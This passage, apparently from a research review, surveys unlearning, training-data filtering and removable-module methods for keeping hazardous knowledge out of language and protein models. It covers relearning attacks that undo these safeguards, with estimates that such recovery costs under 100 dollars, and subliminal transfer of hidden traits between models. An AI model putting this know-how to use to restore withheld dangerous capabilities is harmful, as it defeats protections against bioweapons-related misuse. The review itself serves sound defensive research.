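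Deeb and Roger used Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and three sets of facts from its pretraining: dates of events, general academic questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In each run, T contained 628 multiple-choice questions and V contained 157. They tested GradDiff, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, and set the strength of each so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%.

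Fine-tuning on T restored accuracy on V to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning, for every method and all three sets. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent this. With RMU on the dates, accuracy on V still returned to a high level even when unlearning was strong enough to cut accuracy on the retain questions to 25%, the level of guessing.

The 88% is a ratio of raw accuracies, so it slightly overstates how much knowledge returned. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing still gets 25% right by guessing. If the original model scored 70%, guessing alone would count as 36% recovery, and 88% recovery would mean that the model had still regained about 81% of its original lead over guessing.

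The result was different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, taught the model these facts by fine-tuning, and then made it unlearn them. Recovery remained high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never learned these facts reached 31.2% accuracy at best after training on T, so those two methods may have come close to removal. TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark, also uses facts about invented authors that researchers add by fine-tuning, so success on it may be weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge from pretraining.

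Failure to recover V would not prove removal either. If a model hid each fact separately, training on T might unlock only T. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by making a model hide some people's birthdays while still answering about others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on T quickly brought it back to 83%. So the test can detect fairly selective hiding, at least in this artificial example. It cannot assess skills such as programming, because there is no obvious way to divide a skill so that learning one part doesn't help with the others.

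### What later studies found

The finding that unlearned models recover their knowledge after modest extra training has held up well. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) cites seven studies that report it, including Deeb and Roger's. The survey by Shankar and colleagues cites a comparison in which unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than safety fine-tuning, which only trains a model to refuse.

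Newer methods often do much better on the usual tests, but relearning remains a problem for many of them. *BLADE* (2026) reports a score of 0.970 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness in a TOFU test, where the runner-up scored 0.828. Both methods did worse after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forget set. Models treated with the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) relearned the data more slowly than those treated with older methods, but faster than a model retrained without it. *SHRED* (2026) also uses a retrained model as a baseline, to measure how much a model could learn from the 40 relearning examples alone.

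How much knowledge returns depends on how the unlearning is done. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, carried out 50 unlearning runs and then fine-tuned each model in the same way. What a model unlearned while its loss on the retain set stayed within 0.1% of the starting value mostly remained unlearned, but what it unlearned after that usually came back. Stronger unlearning may have done so little in Deeb and Roger's experiments because it mainly added reversible changes. *RepSelect* (2026), which also restricts what unlearning may change, reports substantially less recovery than five other methods across five datasets and three models. The 88% figure therefore describes the methods of 2024 and is no longer typical of the best ones.

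### Matching a model that never saw Korean

The problem may lie only in crude unlearning objectives, which train a model to give every token the same probability or to avoid the right ones. A model that has never seen Korean does neither. An unlearned model might be safe if it behaved exactly like a reference model never trained on the material. Lee and colleagues tested this idea on models small enough that they could train the reference as well.

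They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean. They trained the reference, which they call the oracle, on the English alone, with the same architecture. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the oracle. For each position in a text, the oracle gives a probability p(x) to every possible next token x, and the bilingual model gives a probability q(x). Training minimised the KL divergence

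Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x)),

summed over all tokens x, on English and Korean text in equal parts. The bilingual model thus learned to write English as the oracle does and to be as bad at Korean as the oracle is. This is more than any real unlearning method could achieve, since a developer who already had the oracle would just use it.

As a control, a network with random starting weights was trained in the same way to copy the oracle. The divergence fell nearly to zero in both cases, so the three models behaved almost identically on these texts.

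Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 updates, about 8 million tokens, or less than 1% of the Korean the bilingual model had originally seen. They repeated this with ten learning rates and compared the best result for each model at each point. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the copy that started from random weights learned it at nearly the oracle's pace. A second experiment, with models of 300 million weights that knew addition and subtraction and had to lose multiplication and division, showed the same pattern.

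The control rules out the most obvious objection, that the advantage in Korean came from differences left by imperfect imitation. The random-start copy was also imperfect, but it had no such advantage. The two copies differed in the weights they started from. Matching the behaviour of a model that never had a skill therefore does not show that the skill is gone. This is a reason to prefer the formal definition of unlearning given earlier, which compares distributions over weights, to any definition that compares outputs.

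### Skills behind a wrapper

If the bilingual model behaves like the oracle but relearns Korean faster, its weights must still contain some of the machinery for Korean. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They argue that fine-tuning rarely alters a skill C learned in pretraining, and usually adds a small transformation g on top, which they call a wrapper, so that the model computes g(C(x)) instead of C(x).

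In their simplest example, Jain and colleagues took a small model that had learned to count the letter *a* in a string and fine-tuned it to count *b*. In the fine-tuning strings, *b* usually or always occurred exactly once more than *a*, so the model could solve most of them by counting *a* and adding one. When they deleted between 5 and 15 neurons from the fine-tuned model, it went back to counting *a*. A linear probe could also read the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned model's inner layers, although the model no longer output it.

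They then tested the idea on models that write short children's stories. Some had learned to include plot twists and were then fine-tuned not to. The table shows how often twists appeared when the models were trained to write them again. It covers only the fine-tuning method that had cut twists to the level of a model never trained on them.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 updates | After 300 | After 3,000 |
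|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed models had a clear head start, but the never-trained model caught up by the end. These percentages are all close to multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each was computed from very few stories, so small differences between cells mean little. The training losses are stronger evidence of the head start, because the suppressed models' losses fell within 30 to 300 updates to a level that the never-trained models did not reach.

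Jain and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning in small models, mostly at low learning rates, and a higher rate sometimes did change the underlying skill. But studies of unlearning have found similar evidence. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested whether the middle layers of an unlearned language model favoured the correct answer to a question over a random wrong one. A model without the knowledge should favour the correct answer about half the time, but some layers did so only about 20% of the time. The model could not be wrong that reliably without information about which answer is right. The paper attributes this to neurons that unlearning recruits to suppress the answer, while the knowledge stays in place. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

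The wrapper account also fits Deeb and Roger's odd result with the invented birthdays. If fine-tuning makes only shallow changes to the model, then facts learned by fine-tuning are stored in those changes, and further fine-tuning can remove them.

### Dominant and minor components

The wrapper account doesn't explain why a little training on some facts should restore others. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation based on the geometry of representations. They collected the representations of forget texts in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the representations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for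 the rest.

Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and fine-tuning on T mainly restored them, often by more than 90%. The minor components changed less during unlearning, and those changes were harder to reverse. The pattern was similar for several unlearning objectives, including RMU.

A simplified model of the training process predicts this. If component k has variance σ_k², the share of the unlearning that T_r relearning steps undo along it is approximately

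1 − exp(−c σ_k² T_r),

where c is a constant. Suppose a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time fine-tuning has undone 90% of the change along the dominant component, it has undone only about 2% along the minor one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the dominant components carry what related texts have in common, such as topic and sentence structure, while the minor ones carry what is specific to each text. That would explain how training on T restores V. It repairs the shared part, and the specific part was never damaged.

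To remedy this, they subtracted the dominant components from the representations before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor components. They combined this with existing methods, including Sondej and Yang's CIR, which filters common components out of each weight update. The table gives accuracy on V after unlearning and then after fine-tuning on T. Guessing would score about 25%. MLP Breaking, a relative of RMU, makes the outputs of certain layers as unlike the originals as possible.

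| Method | WMDP, cybersecurity | WMDP, biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 33.0%, then 64.3% |
| RMU on minor components | 28.8%, then 53.9% | 28.0%, then 48.7% | 30.8%, then 54.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3%, then 55.8% | 29.9%, then 58.8% | 27.0%, then 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2%, then 37.2% | 22.1%, then 29.7% | 32.7%, then 39.4% |
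| MLP Breaking with CIR, on minor components | 25.9%, then 31.6% | 22.8%, then 26.4% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

The approach in the last row is a large improvement on the methods of 2024, with almost no loss of general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%. The approach also reduced recovery in two other models of similar size, from the Gemma and Qwen families.

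The evidence for the explanation is more mixed. Most of the gain comes from CIR, and targeting minor components without it made little difference on the two WMDP sets. But the choice of directions seems to matter. When Xiao and colleagues subtracted the same number of random directions, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions came back to 37.6%, compared with 31.6% when they subtracted the dominant ones. An alternative addition to CIR, which looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, did better on the cybersecurity questions (28.5% after fine-tuning) and worse on the other two sets. By the paper's figures, V had only about 41 WMDP questions on cybersecurity and 29 on biology, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

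Xiao and colleagues also did not test other ways of recovering the knowledge, such as adversarial prompts or quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision and can accidentally undo unlearning. If the knowledge had been removed, accuracy on this test would be near 25% after fine-tuning on T, but other tests might still recover some knowledge from a model with that score.

### Distilling into a new network

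If the old weights preserve a skill, a developer can try discarding them. In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, the copy that started from random weights was nearly as slow to relearn Korean as the oracle it had copied. A developer has no oracle, but can copy an unlearned model that behaves roughly like one. So Lee and colleagues used each of the three standard methods to make a model unlearn Korean, then trained a new, randomly initialised network to copy the resulting model's outputs. This kind of training is called distillation, and the original model is called the teacher and the copy the student.

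The students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as the never-trained reference. The same was true of multiplication and division, though less so for the RMU student. RMU had produced a poor teacher for arithmetic, with 62% accuracy on the skills to be kept, compared with 80% for MaxEnt.

The main advantage over filtering and retraining is that far less data needs labels. To filter the data, a developer has to decide whether to remove each document. Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and distillation needed none. The student can train on Korean text along with everything else because it learns to match the teacher's uninformative predictions on that text. But full distillation takes as many updates as the original training.

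To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the old weights without discarding them entirely. If θ are the weights of the unlearned model and N is a set of random weights, the student starts from

(1 − α)θ + αβN.

With α = 0 the student is the unlearned model itself, and with α = β = 1 it is a fresh random network. In between, the formula shrinks the old weights and adds noise whose size depends on β. The student then learns to copy the unlearned model until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

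With more damage, relearning was slower and repair took more compute. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with α, and even α = 0.2 had a noticeable effect. For arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55. The size of the noise mattered much less than α. At its strongest, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, at 60% to 80% of the compute. Two other methods designed to resist relearning lost much of their effect within 500 updates.

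The figure of 60–80% may understate UNDO's compute, because it counts training steps and each distillation step also has to run the teacher. By the usual rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, so a teacher the same size as the student adds about a third to each step. That would raise the figure to roughly 80–107%, which makes the saving in compute less certain than the saving in labels.

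### Larger models

The results close to the never-trained reference came from models with 100 million and 300 million weights. Results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion weights and was the largest model on which Lee and colleagues tried UNDO. UNDO made that model more resistant to relearning WMDP material under seven kinds of fine-tuning, but MMLU scores fell by almost 5 points on average, and some other methods balanced robustness and usefulness about as well.

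Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. They distilled Gemma on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion in its original training. Repairing the small models at α = 0.6 had taken a much larger share of the pretraining data, about 35% for language and 20% for arithmetic. With so little data, they could only use α = 0.25 on Gemma. At 0.6, its MMLU score fell from 55% to 25%, which is no better than guessing. They expect AI companies to do better because they have the original data and far more compute. This is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it.

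It is also uncertain how much a student can pick up from a teacher unnoticed. In *subliminal learning*, a student acquires a trait of its teacher by training on text unrelated to that trait. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that this can happen with skills. They taught a language model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary task that no pretraining data could have covered. A student then trained on this teacher's answers to unrelated prompts, after the researchers had removed all digits and task-related words. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the small network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, which is also how UNDO trains its student. Students that saw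 only the teacher's chosen words learned only the format of the answers.

Dubiński and colleagues started teacher and student from the same pretrained model, so their result doesn't directly apply to a fresh random network. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that a preference can pass between models with different starting weights, and even different architectures. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student strengthened the hidden transfer by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. This is a concern for UNDO, which relies on noise to break the link with the old weights.

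The teachers in these studies showed the trait or skill, whereas UNDO's teacher has been trained not to, and a suppressed skill may leave much less trace in the outputs. In Lee and colleagues' small models, the slow relearning suggests that little Korean passed to the student. Checking this in a large model would require a reference model of the same size that was never trained on the unwanted data, and building one means doing the filtering and retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

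## Filtering the training data and the cost of undoing it

A developer who filters the training data aims to release the never-trained reference itself. If the filter catches everything, the model never sees the unwanted subject, and its weights hold nothing to recover, but real filters miss some of the material. Even after perfect filtering, anyone who has the weights can try to teach the model the subject from outside sources. Recent estimates put the computing cost of doing so below 100 dollars for models of up to about 7 billion weights.

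### How a filter chooses what to remove

Pretraining datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter may start with a quick test and apply a more careful one only to the doubtful cases. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model. They used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents that the WMDP team had collected on the subject, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the dataset. A small classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimated how likely each remaining document was to cover the unwanted subject, and they removed those above a threshold. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

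Without the classifier, the filter drops every document that contains two or more key terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues used this stricter version for most of the training because they preferred losing harmless documents to keeping hazardous ones. They compared the two versions for a shorter final phase, where the keyword list alone dropped 9.36% of documents and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%.

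A filter's *recall* is the share of unwanted documents that it catches, and its *precision* is the share of dropped documents that were unwanted. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives the *Deep Ignorance* filter a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. More than half of the documents it dropped were harmless, and it missed one unwanted document in 50. If a dataset held a million unwanted documents, 20,000 would remain after filtering, almost as many as in the WMDP collection.

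Dropping harmless documents mostly hurts a model on subjects related to the filtered one. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and their strict filter also dropped the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, since these contain some biology. The model became worse at those three subjects and slightly better at history and culture, which now took up a larger share of the same amount of training.

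Missed documents can undo much of a filter's effect. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues found that a filtered model's Spanish improved quickly once the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish text. Incomplete filtering may also explain a modest result from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which reduced the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by only a third.

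### Filtering single tokens

Unwanted material sometimes appears in documents about something else. GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents but learned some French because some of those documents quoted French sentences. A filter that works on whole documents has to either discard such a document or keep the quotation.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine from a model while keeping biology, as a harmless stand-in for separating dangerous knowledge from related useful knowledge. To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's representations into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them were far above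 their average. They also labelled neighbouring tokens that showed any sign of these features, so that the labels covered whole phrases as well as technical terms. Labelling the entire dataset this way would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and trained a smaller classifier on it. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

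Rathi and Radford tested two ways of using the labels. With *loss masking*, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. Its training loss is

Σ kₜ · (−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

summed over all positions t in the text, where kₜ is 0 if token xₜ is medical and 1 otherwise. The medical tokens still appear among x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, so the model can learn something about them from the way other words follow them. *Token removal* prevents this by also replacing each medical token with a blank placeholder.

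The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. In one comparison, at 521 million weights, the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, depending on how strict they were. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

They measured the damage by how much compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as the filtered model does. For the largest model, this was about 1/7000 of the filtered model's compute with token removal and about 1/30 with document filtering. The factor of 7,000 is probably rough, because it seems to depend on extending the trend well below the smallest model tested. In this kind of training, compute grows with about the square of model size, so the smallest model used around 1/900 as much as the largest. The factor of 30 lies within the tested range.

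Token filtering and document filtering also lowered the largest models' scores on two medical exams to near chance. When the models answered common health questions in their own words, a separate language model rated the token-filtered models' answers at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering had a smaller effect on answers to the health questions.

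Labelling errors made token filtering much less effective. The best classifier disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors noticeably weakened the filter. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the filtering threshold, which catches more medical tokens but also discards more useful text. In their experiments, large models learned enough from the remaining text to make this reasonable, although stricter filters worsened performance on every subject.

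### Filtered models can still recognise the missing subject

A model that has never learned medicine can still distinguish medical text from other text. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes on each model's representations to separate medical tokens from the rest. The probes did only slightly worse on models trained on filtered data than on the one trained on unfiltered data, and the difference was smaller for larger models.

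Their explanation is that the probe only needs to separate familiar material from unfamiliar material. To check this, they trained probes to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers, both of which the filter had removed. The filtered models did clearly worse than the unfiltered one on this task. So a filtered model can represent medical text as unfamiliar without knowing its content, and a probe that detects medicine as a whole is no evidence that the filter failed.

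This ability is useful for safety training. Rathi and Radford trained the models to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal declined new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase on ordinary questions. The document-filtered model declined ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Filtering out toxic language has given different results. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with less toxic text, and found that they were no more consistently resistant to harmful fine-tuning than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. Rathi and Radford add that toxic text consists mostly of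 words the model has seen in other contexts, so unfamiliarity does not distinguish it from other text.

### Fine-tuning a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. They tested the models on modified versions of the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so a high score may reflect test-taking tricks. One modified version left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Another scored each possible answer separately so that the model could not compare them, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance.

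The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP documents in two passes, totaling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They compared the filtered models with models that had learned the material and then received *circuit breaking*, a treatment that scrambles the representations of unwanted text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning better than the treated ones, and their resistance was more than ten times what earlier work had achieved. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. The filtered models could, however, use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them.

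In a University of Oxford announcement, Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. This goes further than the paper, which describes 10,000 steps as "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand. Their experiment shows that the model resisted a certain amount of training, but not what would happen with more.

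### What recovery costs

Protein language models learn to fill in hidden amino acids in a protein's chain, much as a language model predicts words. Developers often publish the weights of these models, and some have left viral proteins out of the training data as a safeguard. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained filtered models further until they regained the lost ability.

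The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, each on about 315 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms, 4.77% of the dataset. Narrower filters removed only the proteins of certain viruses. The narrowest removed those of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the dataset. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. At 3 billion weights, removing all viral proteins reduced the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements of viral mutations by 0.124.

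Much of this effect came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best. Further training on laboratory measurements from only non-viral proteins also restored some of the lost ability. It closed 63% of the gap between a filtered model and the original unfiltered model, although an unfiltered model given the same training stayed ahead.

To measure recovery, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins and checked every few hundred steps whether they had caught up with an unfiltered model of the same size. They estimated the compute as

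C = (6N + 12Lsd) · D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The term 6N covers the usual work of processing a token and updating the weights. The other term covers attention, the part of the network that compares tokens with one another, and depends on the number of layers L, the maximum length of the input s and the width of the network d. For the largest model, C comes to about 18 billion operations per token.

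The table shows recovery in predicting hidden amino acids for the group of viral proteins where recovery took longest. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations. The paper gives the compute, and the token counts were calculated from the formula and the steps at which the researchers tested the models.

| Model size (weights) | Compute to recover | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
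| 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under 0.14 billion | under 0.05% |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

An H100, a common processor for AI training, can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second. Maiwald and colleagues assume that training uses 34% of this, or about 336 trillion. At that rate, 14 exaFLOPs take about 12 hours and 24 exaFLOPs about 20 hours. Renting an H100 costs around 4 dollars an hour, so the total is about 47 to 79 dollars. The ability to predict the effects of mutations came back sooner, after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, which would cost roughly 16 to 23 dollars.

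Maiwald and colleagues also estimate the cost of undoing the filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* model. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours of fine-tuning on two H200 processors, and Maiwald and colleagues take this to be the total for all four runs. One full run would then need close to 10 processor-hours, or about 50 dollars at 5 dollars an hour. The formula supports this reading, since processing 305 million tokens with 6.9 billion weights takes about 12.6 exaFLOPs, or a little over 10 hours at the same assumed speed.

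Maiwald and colleagues conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than 100 dollars. This is slightly too strong, because they treat 305 million tokens as the amount needed for recovery, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted that amount. The real cost may be higher, but even if recovery took ten times as many tokens, the computing would cost about 500 dollars.

### Ten times stronger and still cheap

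Unlearning is a very weak baseline for the claim that filtering is ten times stronger. O'Brien and colleagues note that fine-tuning could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. If 10,000 steps cost $50, 500 steps cost $2.50, so a safeguard can be many times better than earlier ones and still cost an attacker little to undo.

Filtering's advantage over unlearning also depends on the type of filter. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-weight models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the one treated with RMU, the model with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model predicted medical text much worse than any of the filtered models, so its initial score did not indicate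 how quickly it would recover.

The cost is low because fine-tuning only has to teach the missing subject. The filtered model has already learned to read English and follow a scientific argument, along with a good deal of general biology. The 305 million fine-tuning tokens in *Deep Ignorance* were about 1/1800 of the 550 billion used to train the model. At the same price per token, the original training would have cost around 90,000 dollars. Filtering can at most force an attacker to pay for teaching the subject to an otherwise capable model. Removal, as defined at the start, is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the definition doesn't require recovery to be expensive.

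These estimates leave out the cost of the training material. O'Brien and colleagues expect good material to be the main obstacle for an attacker. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and a collection of truly hazardous information might be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues also say that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such a collection relates to what a model learns from it. Material for protein models is much easier to get, since most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them.

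### Does filtering hold up better in larger models?

The studies agree that filtering makes a bigger difference in larger models. As models grow, filtered ones improve more slowly at the removed subject than unfiltered ones do. They seem to disagree about recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models need a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need a larger share.

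Most of this conflict may come from how the two groups trained their models. If the number of tokens needed for recovery grows with model size N as Nᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, the same value of a can produce both results. Rathi and Radford increased pretraining data in proportion to model size, so recovery tokens as a share of pretraining tokens would change as Nᵃ⁻¹, which falls as N grows. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so the share would change as Nᵃ, which rises.

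The protein results fit this reasonably well. Between 150 million and 3 billion weights, model size grew 20-fold and the tokens needed for recovery roughly tripled, so a is about 0.4. If the pretraining data had also grown 20-fold, the share would have fallen to about a sixth of its earlier value. The rise in tokens is also uncertain for the larger models. The ranges for 650 million and 3 billion weights overlap, partly because the researchers tested the largest model at only four points, and they trained just one model of each kind.

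The total cost matters more to an attacker than the share, and it rises in either case because each token takes more compute in a larger model. If the number of tokens stopped growing, a model with 300 billion weights would cost about 100 times as much to restore as the 3-billion-weight protein model, or $5,000 to $8,000. If the number of tokens kept growing at the same rate, the cost would be $30,000 to $50,000. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate far beyond the measurements, and applying them to chatbots also means extrapolating from proteins to language. They suggest that filtering could stop casual attackers from restoring a very large model, but probably not a well-funded group that has the data.

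### Removable modules

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of gaps in its knowledge. A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that a developer wants to withhold from the public, and training a second large model for the laboratory would be very expensive. Some researchers therefore let the model learn the sensitive subject but try to confine that learning to weights they can delete afterwards.

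Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the basic method. During training, each piece of data comes with a mask that controls which parts of the network learn from it. If a is a number that the network computes internally, the method replaces it with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a).

Here stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The sum always equals a, so the prediction stays the same. With m = 1, the earlier weights learn from the example through this number as usual, and with m = 0 they do not.

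Cloud and colleagues make a subject removable by adding neurons to some layers, using masks to direct most of the learning about that subject into them, and deleting them after training. They then train the model a little more on ordinary text to repair the damage from the deletion. They tested this on children's stories, treating any story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland as unwanted. When they had labelled all of these stories, filtering them out made relearning hardest. Their own method did no better than RMU once they adjusted for their method's weaker general performance.

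When some of the unwanted stories had no label, however, their method beat filtering. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to *absorption*. Once the extra neurons have learned about a subject, they also help predict unlabelled text about it, so the rest of the network has less to learn from that text. In another model, the researchers directed learning about the single word "California" into one position of the representation, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position.

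Shilov and colleagues developed this into *selective gradient masking* (SGTM), which blocks updates to the weights directly. In their Wikipedia experiment, they reserved a small part of each layer of a 254-million-weight model for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so the model learned to work without them. They trained on the remaining articles as usual. At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero.

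They then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filter that removed biology articles | 85 million |
| Filter that also removed related subjects | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM was about seven times as resistant as RMU and about as resistant as filtering. It made training on general subjects 5% to 6% less efficient. Some of its resistance may come from the model being slightly weaker, since its recovery eventually resembled that of a filtered model with less training.

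SGTM's main advantage is that it tolerates imperfect labels. In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million weights, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

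Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several subjects and much larger models. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer. The output of the layer is

h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the general part of the layer, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 if the part is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model reads a text on virology, it uses both the general part and the virology module. The module always learns from the text, while the general weights learn from it only some of the time. On general text, the researchers occasionally switch on a random module, so that the model also works well with modules attached.

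They trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching the four modules on or off gives 16 versions of the model from a single training run. They scored each version by how far through training an ordinary model first reached the same loss, so a score of 0.5 means the version matched the ordinary model halfway through training. GRAM scored close to models trained separately on filtered data, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed.

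When only half of the data was labeled, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85 (lower is better). When all of the data was labeled, GRAM did about as well as a simpler method that trains a filtered model and then adds a small set of extra weights for each subject. Unlike GRAM's modules, these sets of extra weights interfered with one another when the researchers switched on several at once.

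Roland and colleagues then tested seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with virology kept and the other subjects removed. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, apart from a jump in its virology score at 5 billion, which the researchers attribute to the method's settings. Larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed subjects and recovered less after fine-tuning. But the researchers caution in a blog post that these scores are relative. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

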